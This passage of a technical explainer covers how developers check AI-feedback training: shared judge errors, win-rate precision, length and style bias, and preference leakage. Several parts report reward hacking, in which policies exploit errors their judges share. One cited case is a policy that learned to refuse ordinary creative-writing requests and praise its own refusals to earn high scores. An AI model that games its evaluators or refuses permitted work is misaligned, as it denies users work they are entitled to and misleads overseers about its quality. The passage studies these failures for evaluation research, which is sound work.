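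Reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline responses that resemble their training data, but outside that range they may all be wrong in the same way. Growing disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but continued agreement is weak reassurance because it may only mean that the policy is exploiting an error they share. In this case, simple counts of lists, characters and numbers revealed problems that five reward models did not detect.

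### Errors that language model judges share

A prompted judge from another company may be a less safe check than its different training data and design suggest. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. They examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to about 12,000. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the smaller group of models and 42% in the larger. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

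Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the other models. This inflated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, particularly those from the same provider, because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge marked correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

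Shared errors can hide part of a real improvement. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks the policy's answers right when they match its own. Before training, the policy gets 60 of those 80 right and everything else wrong. On the 20 questions that both get wrong, it gives the judge's answer 60% of the time, which adds 12 matches and brings its judged score to 72. After training, the policy gets 90 questions right, including all 80 that the judge gets right. Both are now wrong on ten questions and agree on six of them, so the judged score is 86. The judged score has risen by 14 points, although the policy has improved by 30.

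Similarity also affects judges that assess written answers without a key. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark answers from a range of models to difficult questions. They measured each model's similarity to the judge as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracies. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a larger Llama model on 67%, although their accuracies on multiple-choice versions were 41% and 51%.

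A policy that comes to resemble its judge could therefore score higher without becoming more accurate. Preference leakage, a judge's bias towards policies trained on a related model's data, raises the same concern. Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A stronger checking judge may thus make fewer errors, but its remaining errors may be more likely to match the training judge's.

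### Is a judge from another family enough?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two things that determine how often a pair of models will accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

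The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that unrelated errors would produce, and the rest comes from correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while leaving ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

The researchers studied 15 models from five families, mainly with probes, simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some of the models that appeared only in cross-family pairs were less accurate, which hid part of the benefit. With those models excluded, the benefit was still at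 most about one percentage point, while false agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would learn more by measuring a particular pair than by checking whether the two models come from different companies.

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to find some shared errors without labels. They gave two models a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. This gives a minimum rate of shared errors, which can be far below the true rate because the method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that typical pairs of models both accepted in their written answers were false, but the method could certify only 2% to 11%. The models were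 judging fixed claims, and the researchers suspect that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's writing.

Different kinds of judge can also make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language model judges with decision models, which output only a probability for each permitted verdict. Both kinds assessed responses against rubrics, or lists of criteria, for which human judgements were available. On 84 of the most confident errors made by Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, three language model judges gave the same wrong verdict in 96.0% of cases, whereas 50.3% would be expected if their errors were unrelated. For a decision model from Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

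Some of these may not be ordinary errors. Most of Jev's confident errors were on items where the human raters had disagreed, and the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. The problem remains in either case for a developer who wants to know what people would think. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

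### When averaging several judges helps

Developers often use a panel of judges to reduce the influence of any one judge. In the model at the start of this section, training on the average of n reward models divides the private variance by n but leaves the shared variance unchanged. The real part of the training gain is 50% with one reward model and 62.5% with five, and it cannot exceed 66.7% however many are used.

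Averaging several checking models improves a check of the average gain only to the extent that some of them avoid the training judge's mistakes. If they all shared the judge's error, each model's score would rise by 1.5, and so would their average. If half of them lacked that error, the average would rise by 1.25, closer to the true gain of 1.

A developer can draw n reward models independently from the same source, such as repeated training runs, and optimize a policy for their average. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as n grows, this policy approaches the quality of one optimized for the mean of all the reward models the source could produce. The expected difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models' errors cancel in that mean, the policy becomes as good as one trained on the true reward, but if the errors are shared, it converges on the result of training with a biased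 reward. This explains both the gains and the remaining hacks in the work of Eisenstein and colleagues. Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume perfect optimization and bounded scores, and they did not test ensembles themselves.

For panels of judges, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of effective votes,

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. No number of similar judges could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. At the same correlation, three judges, the size of a reference panel used in research on rubric training, would provide 1.7.

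The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items. The best single judge was right on 71.8%, and nine judges with unrelated errors would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different model families. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456, and standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and judges with unrelated errors.

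Panels are still useful because a developer needs labels to know which judge is best, and a panel protects against choosing a bad one. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers product labelling for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations had only about 2.6 effective votes but was more accurate than any of its members. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so adding a judge from another family helped more than adding another prompt for the same model.

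The number of effective votes also depends on how it is defined. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li (2026) found that 32 judges were worth about two votes by a measure based on right and wrong answers, but 2.3 to 6.5 by measures based on how well the judges reproduce the spread of human opinion. Li also found that replacing one or two members of a small panel could make it 25% to 56% more diverse, by one of these measures, and slightly more accurate.

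All of these panels judged fixed items, but a policy in training can learn to give more of the responses its judges get wrong. Suppose every judge on a panel accepts a kind of bad answer that makes up 1% of the starting policy's responses. With the one-point bonus and KL penalty from the earlier medical example, optimal training would raise that share to 60%. The panel would have looked 99% reliable before training, and its members would still agree with each other afterwards.

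## How does a judge model compare a policy before and after training?

After choosing a checking judge, a developer has to turn its verdicts into a number, usually a win rate, that shows whether training helped.

The trained policy and an opponent answer the same set of held-out prompts. The opponent is either the policy before training or a fixed outside model, called the baseline. The judge receives each prompt and both responses, without labels showing which model wrote which, and picks the better response or declares a tie. A win for the trained policy counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the win rate is the average over all prompts. Two equally good models should each get 50%.

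How ties are counted can change the result considerably. If a policy wins on 40% of prompts, ties on 30% and loses on 30%, its win rate is 55% if each tie counts as half a win, 57% if ties are dropped and 40% if they count as losses. Some judges output a probability instead of a verdict, which avoids the choice because a near-tie counts as about 0.5.

A judge can also score each response alone, for example from 0 to 9. This takes fewer judgments when there are many responses, since eight responses need only eight scores but 28 pairwise comparisons. When Liu and colleagues trained a policy with a judge that compared pairs, training took about six times as long as with a judge that gave single scores. However, single scores can reach a ceiling. Most of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum of 9 from those judges, after which the score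 could not show any further change. A direct comparison can still separate two responses that would both get a 9, but it describes a model only in relation to its opponent.

### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval 2.0, one of two benchmarks that have made this procedure standard. It uses 805 instructions typical of what people asked an early chatbot demo. GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline responses and also acts as the judge. For each instruction, the judge receives the two responses in random order and outputs its probability of preferring the evaluated model's response.

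Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' responses. They grouped the prompts by topic, had GPT-4 Turbo rate each one for qualities such as specificity and the need for problem-solving, and drew 500 prompts from the highly rated topics. The judge writes its own solution to the prompt, then compares the two responses on a five-point scale. It repeats the comparison with the responses in the opposite order. A Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into scores, with a heavy defeat counting more than a narrow one.

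| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 general instructions | 500 hard prompts | 500 hard prompts, 250 creative-writing prompts |
| Usual judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |
| Baseline | GPT-4 Turbo | An early GPT-4 | o3-mini (hard), Gemini 2.0 Flash (creative) |

Researchers were still using Arena-Hard-V2 when Liu and colleagues published their results in March 2026, but its baselines had become easy to beat. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 86.8% on the hard prompts and 92.4% on creative writing.

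Both benchmarks are well regarded because their rankings agree with Chatbot Arena's human votes. But those rankings cover models that differ widely in quality, and a developer usually wants to compare two versions of one policy. A benchmark can rank models much as people do and still often fail to tell two of them apart. Li and colleagues found that MT-Bench, an older benchmark, ranked 20 models with a rank correlation of 89.9% with human rankings, yet its 95% confidence intervals were so wide that they separated only 22.6% of the pairs of models, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

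### How precise is a win rate?

For a win rate W on n prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 · √(W(1 − W) / n).

A win rate of 55% on 805 prompts has a margin of 3.4 percentage points, or a range of about 51.6% to 58.4%. This barely supports the conclusion that the judge prefers the trained policy. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 9,500 prompts. Ties also reduce the margin, to 2.9 points in the example with 30% ties.

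The choice of opponent also affects precision. Suppose training improves a policy by 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale, enough to beat the starting policy 55% of the time. In a direct comparison, that is 5 points above even, with a margin of error of 3.4. If the developer instead compares both versions with an outside baseline that the starting policy beats 30% of the time, the win rate rises to 34.4%. This gain of 4.4 points can't be distinguished from chance, because the margin for the difference between two independent win rates is 4.6. Analysing the difference prompt by prompt narrows the margin if both versions tend to win on the same prompts, but the direct comparison is simpler. An outside baseline is more useful for comparing many policies with one another.

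The baseline should be about as good as the policy. If the starting policy wins 90% of the time, the improvement in this example adds only 1.7 points to its win rate, and if it wins 10% of the time, about 2 points. With 500 prompts, the margin of error on each win rate is about 2.6 points, which is larger than either gain. The small Qwen model that Wang, Hao and colleagues trained on health questions was similarly weak relative to its baseline, with an Arena-Hard score of about 10. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) suggests that several baselines might give tighter intervals than one. Its evidence is that Chatbot Arena, where each model is compared with many others, separated every pair of models, but it also had many more comparisons.

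Asking the judge the same question several times can reduce the margin of error only so far, because some of the variation comes from differences between prompts. Suppose the judge prefers the trained policy with probability 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.2 on the other half, so the expected win rate is 55%. On 805 prompts, the margin is 3.4 points with one vote per prompt, 2.7 with five, and 2.4 even with an unlimited number. For the same reason, Arena-Hard's 1,000 verdicts per model aren't independent. Treating them as independent would give a margin of 3.1 points for a win rate near 50%, but the correct margin would be 4.4 if both answer orders always produced the same verdict. A developer who estimates the margin by bootstrapping (recalculating the win rate on random redraws of the data) should therefore redraw whole prompts along with all their verdicts.

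These margins cover only the luck of the draw in prompts and votes, not the judge's biases, which can be much larger.

### Position bias

Many judges favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first in 30% of comparisons, and in the rest prefers the trained policy's response 60% of the time. The trained policy's win rate is then 72% if its response always comes first and 42% if it always comes second. A developer who used only one order could therefore report either a large gain or a clear loss.

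AlpacaEval randomises the order, so the bias cancels on average but adds noise. Arena-Hard judges both orders, so the bias cancels on each prompt. In the example, both methods give an expected win rate of 57%, which still understates the real gain. On prompts where the judge reacts only to position, the two orders always produce one win and one loss, which pulls the result towards 50%.

Running both orders also measures the strength of the bias. The gap between 72% and 42% equals the 30% of prompts on which position decides. Dividing the observed 7-point lead over 50% by the remaining 70% gives a 10-point lead, which recovers the 60% win rate if the policy is equally strong on the prompts where the judge ignored content. A developer should report this gap for each pair of models, since a judge probably relies on position more often when the responses are hard to tell apart.

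### Length bias and length control

Judges often prefer longer answers, so training can easily raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. Dubois and colleagues measured this effect by adding one sentence to the prompts of GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's baseline. The model beat its ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise. Asking for detail therefore raised its win rate about 14 points above the 50% expected for a model compared with itself, without any training.

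Their remedy is a regression that predicts what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. For a policy m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the predicted probability that the policy wins is

σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x).

σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The θ terms represent the general strength of the two models, and the last term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh levels off, an answer already much longer than the other gains little from further length. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's verdicts on this policy. After fitting the formula to the verdicts, the developer sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions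 over all instructions.

Suppose φ is 0.6, the policy's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and its real advantage is 0.2. Ignoring differences between instructions, the ordinary win rate is σ(0.2 + 0.6 · 0.76), or 66%. Removing the length term lowers it to σ(0.2), or 55%, so length accounts for about 11 of the 16 percentage points by which the policy's win rate exceeded 50%.

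Length control greatly reduced the effect of the added sentences. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The largest falls in the ranking were among open models trained with reinforcement learning from feedback. The win rate of a Mistral model trained by DPO, with the best of 16 samples used for each answer, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%, while that of a version of GPT-4 whose answers were less than half as long rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

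The length correction is incomplete and can be gamed. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the length requested in the prompt still moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Dubois and colleagues gamed the correction by cutting a GPT-4 model's weak answers to a few characters and leaving its best ones intact, so the regression attributed the poor results to shortness. This raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ reduced it to 12.2%.

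That penalty can distort the result when training lengthens every answer by a similar amount. The regression estimates φ by comparing prompts where the policy's answer was much longer with prompts where it wasn't. If the length difference hardly varies between prompts, the regression can't separate the effect of length from that of quality, and the penalty favors attributing the advantage to the policy rather than to length. A developer can check for this by asking the trained policy for shorter answers and judging those.

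Length control can also remove a real gain. If the policy in the earlier medical example learned to mention drug interactions, its answers would become longer and better, and the regression might attribute part of that improvement to length.

### Style control

Arena-Hard extends the same idea to formatting. Its style control adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: answer length and the density of headings, bold text and lists. Li and colleagues tested it by giving Llama-3.1-70B different style instructions.

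| Instruction | Ordinary score | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use more formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Use no formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking a model for detail raised its score by 9 points without style control but lowered it by 2 points with style control. Li and colleagues conclude that a model cannot game the controlled score by changing length or formatting. None of these instructions raised that score, but asking for more formatting lowered it by almost 7 points, so it still depended on style. This looks like an overcorrection, which could make a policy that learned to format its answers heavily appear to have become worse.

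Style control can reverse the order of models. On the late-2024 leaderboard of LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, o1-mini ranked first with 92.0 without style control and fourth with 79.3 with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers were half as long, moved from third to first. The changes can be even larger on Arena-Hard-V2. In the creative-writing results that Liu and colleagues published, OpenThinker2-32B dropped from 35.3% to 4.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 22.8% to 47.2%. When a correction is this large, a developer should report both figures and be wary of a gain that appears in only one.

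Style control adjusts only for the features on its list. The policy that learned to refuse creative-writing requests and praise its own refusals scored 85.6% without style control and 89.6% with it.

The win rate also depends on which model is the judge. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge Mistral Large against GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large won 32.7% of the time with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% with itself. The win rates differed even though all three judges ranked the five models in the test in the same order. A developer who changes judges between two measurements therefore needs to have the new judge evaluate the old responses too, so that the win rates are comparable.

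### What should the trained policy be compared with?

If a judge prefers the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's, AI feedback may not be the reason, because the training may have changed several things at once. In early 2024, Sharma and colleagues examined the common practice of fine-tuning a model on answers written by GPT-3.5 and then training it on preferences from GPT-4. The second stage introduced both AI feedback and a stronger model, so comparing the policy before and after that stage could not separate their effects.

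Sharma and colleagues trained several base models using about 46,000 prompts. In one arm, each model trained on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%. In another, it trained on GPT-4's answers to all of the prompts. Both arms used the same prompts, so neither had the advantage of more data.

After fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers, training with AI feedback could add more than 10 points to the win rate, and only Llama 7B gained much less than the others. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 wrote the first-stage answers as well as giving the feedback, the feedback stage added little or nothing. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had therefore come from using a weak teacher, GPT-3.5, in the first stage. Results were similar when Claude both wrote the answers and gave the feedback.

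To explain this, Sharma and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 responses. The teacher's responses were typically better than about 80% of the 100, and the student's were better than about 40%. The critic could rank only what the student produced, so it had hardly any excellent responses to reinforce. Imitating the teacher therefore gave a better result than training on the critic's feedback, even though the critic's preferences were correct. They note that feedback could still do better if the student's samples sometimes surpassed the teacher's.

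The same judge supplied the preferences and did the evaluation, which favoured AI feedback and makes its lack of an advantage more convincing. But this may also have favoured imitation, because a policy trained on GPT-4's answers probably resembles GPT-4, and judges tend to favour related models. This weakens the comparison between training on GPT-4's answers and training on GPT-3.5's answers followed by AI feedback. It is a smaller problem for the finding that feedback added little after training on GPT-4's answers, because both of those policies had learned from GPT-4's writing. Sharma and colleagues also measured win rates without controlling for length. They warn against extending their conclusions to human feedback, where people may recognise better answers than they have the time or knowledge to write.

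Later work should also compare against the cheapest alternative use of the same resources. A developer who can pay for a strong model's preferences could instead use that model to write example answers.

### Better prompts and more samples

Prompting can produce some gains without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the starting model when that model is given a few worked examples or told to reason step by step. Similarly, if training has made answers more detailed, the comparison should include the starting policy prompted for more detail.

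A more demanding comparison uses best-of-n sampling from the starting policy. The training judge picks the best of n responses to each prompt, and the checking judge compares these with the trained policy's single responses. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, the system Samba-CoE-v0.2 had a length-controlled win rate of 27.6% with ordinary sampling and 31.5% with the best of 16. A training run that raised this system's win rate by four points would have done about as well as selection among 16 samples. That could still be worthwhile, because best-of-16 sampling takes 16 times as much computation every time someone uses the model, but it would be weak evidence that the policy had learned to write responses it could not write before.

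### Training with random rewards

One control keeps the training procedure but removes the information from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. A developer who had only the second run would have credited the rewards with the whole gain, although correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random ones.

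One of several proposed explanations for why spurious rewards can improve accuracy, given in the Interconnects newsletter article *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, is that training makes the model use an existing skill, reasoning in computer code, more often. With spurious rewards, the share of answers using code rose from about 65% to more than 90%, and accuracy rose with it in these runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) generalises this explanation to other useful behaviour, which random updates can make more available if the starting model can already produce it in response to the prompt.

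Part of the gain may also come from underestimating the starting model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that the official chat format sharply reduced the accuracy of the untrained Qwen models. Training in that format can then look like progress in mathematics when the model is partly learning the format. The paper also attributes unreliable results in this area to contamination, meaning that a model has already seen test questions in its training data.

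The effect depends heavily on the model and the set-up, so a published result for random rewards cannot replace running the control on the policy in question. In the same replication, random rewards gave little benefit to the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that already followed instructions, and they left Llama-3.1-8B no better or worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, includes a study that trained Qwen2.5-7B by PPO and inverted the rewards for some of the questions. With 40% inverted, the model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% for correct rewards. With 50% inverted, which leaves no overall information about correctness, it learned nothing.

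These experiments used problems with known answers, but the control is easy to adapt to AI feedback. The developer shuffles the training judge's scores among the responses to each prompt, then trains a second policy on them with the same prompts, settings and number of updates. The checking judge compares this policy with the one trained on the real scores. Apart from chance differences between runs, any advantage of the policy trained on the real scores must come from information in those scores.

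That information includes the judge's errors, such as giving summaries higher scores for sounding confident in the earlier medical example. A checking judge that makes the same errors would therefore still prefer the second policy.

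## Can a judge kept out of training still favour the trained model?

A judge whose scores played no part in training can still favour the trained policy for reasons other than quality. The policy may have learned from data that the judge or a related model produced, and so write in a style that the judge favours. It may also have learned a way to get undeservedly high scores from its training judge that works on other judges too.

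### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses more than their quality justifies. A judge that usually picks its own responses may not have this bias, because its responses may be better. Even a judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a right one may only be guessing because the question is too hard for it.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) devised a control for such guessing. They took cases in which the judge's own response was worse than a rival's and recorded the probability that the judge chose its own. They then repeated the measurement with an equally poor response from another model in place of the judge's. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. On AlpacaEval prompts, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own worse responses with a probability of 39.1%, but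 subtracting the control left only 6.8 percentage points. About half of the results they reproduced from four earlier papers lost statistical significance under this control.

The self-preference that remained was larger in stronger judges. For Qwen2.5 judges on the same prompts, it was zero or slightly negative up to 3 billion parameters, 4.9 points at 7 billion and 11.9 points at 32 billion. This matters because developers tend to use the strongest judge they can afford.

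Judges also favour models from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families judge one another's responses to 194 prompts. No judge scored its own responses. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the win rates that different judges gave the same family. Qwen's responses, for example, won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three. All four families had higher win rates with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

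Familiarity may explain part of this preference. The judges' own predictions gave text from their own family about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) of other text. When Awuni and colleagues took this into account, the estimated family effect fell by 61%, though they do not claim that familiarity causes the preference.

A judge's constant bias towards its own model family has little effect on a before-and-after comparison. If the policy and the checking judge are both Qwen models, the judge may favour the trained policy, but it would also have favoured the starting policy, so the two advantages roughly cancel. The comparison becomes misleading when training makes the policy more like the judge, because only the trained version benefits from that added similarity.

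### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies this bias in judges related to the model that produced the policy's training data.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They started from versions without instruction training, since that training might already have included other models' writing. The three models that had written the answers then judged the fine-tuned models against each other on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

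These are the AlpacaEval win rates for two of the Mistral students:

| Judge | Student trained on GPT-4o's answers | Student trained on Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each student wins under its own judge, so the choice of judge determines the winner. The preference leakage score measures how far, in relative terms, each student's win rate with its own judge exceeds its average across both judges. The GPT-4o student wins 55.1% with its own judge, which is 19.9% above its average of 45.95%. The Gemini student wins 63.2% with its own judge, which is 16.9% above its average of 54.05%. The leakage score is the mean of these two increases, 18.4%.

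This is a relative measure, so it does not mean that a judge adds 18.4 points to a win rate. If there are no ties, the score equals

g / (4m(1 − m)),

where g is the gap between the two judges' win rates for one student and m is the average of those win rates. Here g is 18.3 points. The denominator is never more than 1, so the gap can't be larger than the score. If both judges are equally biased, each is wrong by only half the gap.

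The score also cannot show which judge is more accurate. Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' responses to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Gemini favoured its own students most, and Llama favoured its own least, relative to the majority votes of these three people.

### How much leaks through different kinds of training?

The researchers varied the relationship between the judge and the source of the training data, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

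| Source of the training answers | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers to the same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers to different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family but another series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

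The bias was almost as strong when the judge's style reached the student through an intermediate model. A developer who trains on a public dataset may therefore have a leakage problem without knowing it, if its creators used a model that had learned from the judge. It mattered much less whether the judge came from the same company as the student's teacher. GPT-4 Turbo showed a moderate bias towards a student of GPT-4o, and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed little.

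All of these students learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce another model's text. In AI-feedback training, the other model usually supplies only preferences. Li and colleagues also tested this case by fine-tuning Mistral on answers written by people, then training it by DPO on GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between pairs of responses. The average leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that a model picks up much less of a judge's style from its preferences than from its writing.

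The evidence for even this smaller effect is mixed. The DPO score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard but only 2.7% on AlpacaEval. Changing the judge on AlpacaEval therefore moved the win rate by at most 2.7 points, which is less than the margin of error for a typical win rate on its 805 prompts. Rewording the judges' instructions also moved some of the fine-tuned students' Arena-Hard scores by 6 to 10 points. However, DPO on a fixed set of pairs is fairly mild optimization, and hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning against a judge could leak more.

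Many developers also combine the two kinds of training, as in the two-stage method that Sharma and colleagues examined. If the checking judge wrote the answers used for fine-tuning, comparing the trained model with the original base model includes the leakage from fine-tuning. Comparing it with the policy just before preference training mostly excludes that leakage, because both versions have learned the judge's style.

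### Where leakage was small or absent

Some pairs of judges showed almost no leakage. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the average score was −0.1% with the Mistral students and 1.7% with the Qwen students. For Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was −3.5% with Mistral and 0.9% with Qwen. Claude's other pairings scored between 10.4% and 14.8%. A score near zero does not mean that both judges are neutral, because two judges that prefer the same style may each favour both students over models trained on other data. A score based only on those two students would miss this.

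Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming, where judging is more subjective. It rose with the share of training data that came from the related model, with no apparent safe threshold. It was also generally higher in smaller student models. Li and colleagues suggest that small models may mainly learn the surface features that recur throughout the data.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) found no such bias in a more specialised setting, AI coaching for dental hygiene. It trained two student models on Claude-generated data and used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as judges. If training on Claude's text had caused favouritism, Claude should have rated the students more favourably relative to GPT as the training set grew from 1,000 examples to its full size. No measure showed this in both students. The test would miss a bias that was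 already at full strength after 1,000 examples, and its measures included correctness and hallucination, which depend less on taste than a general preference does. The result is still good evidence that a judge sharing its origin with the training data does not always show a noticeable bias.

### Can a developer remove the inherited advantage?

To find out what the judges were responding to, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' responses while keeping their meaning. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, removing stylistic habits lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting habits lowered it to 9.8%. For the Llama and Gemini students, either change lowered the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Replacing individual words and phrases usually lowered the score less.

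A developer can run a similar test by having an unrelated model rewrite the responses from before and after training, and then judging the rewrites. If the trained policy's lead shrinks, part of it came from presentation. That part may still be a real improvement, such as clearer writing. The rewriting model may also damage the content or impose its own style.

When asked to identify their own students' responses, the judges were right only 30% to 53% of the time on tasks with two possible answers. A small classifier trained on the responses identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. A judge may therefore be influenced by a policy's style even if it fails to identify that policy's responses when asked.

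Li and colleagues also tested corrections on comparisons that people had already labelled. GPT-4 was the judge, and one response in each pair came from a "student", a model trained on GPT-4's outputs, such as Vicuna. They measured error bias, the difference between two error rates. If the judge wrongly picks the student in 30% of the cases where people preferred the other response, and wrongly rejects it in 12% of the cases where people preferred the student, the error bias is 18 points.

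| Correction | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against favouritism | 18.3 |
| Asking the judge to reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| Subtracting one overall estimate of the bias | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration estimates the judge's bias from similar comparisons in a separate set and adjusts each new verdict for it. It was the only correction that helped much, but the developer needs suitable comparisons to estimate the bias. Paraphrasing failed, which is surprising because rewriting had lowered the leakage score so much. The two tests used different judges, students and rewriting methods, so rewriting is more useful for diagnosing leakage than for reliably correcting the judge's bias.

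### A false gain that several checks confirmed

Exploits can produce a much larger false gain than inherited style can. In the clearest example, from Liu and colleagues, the policy learned to refuse ordinary requests and praise its own refusals.

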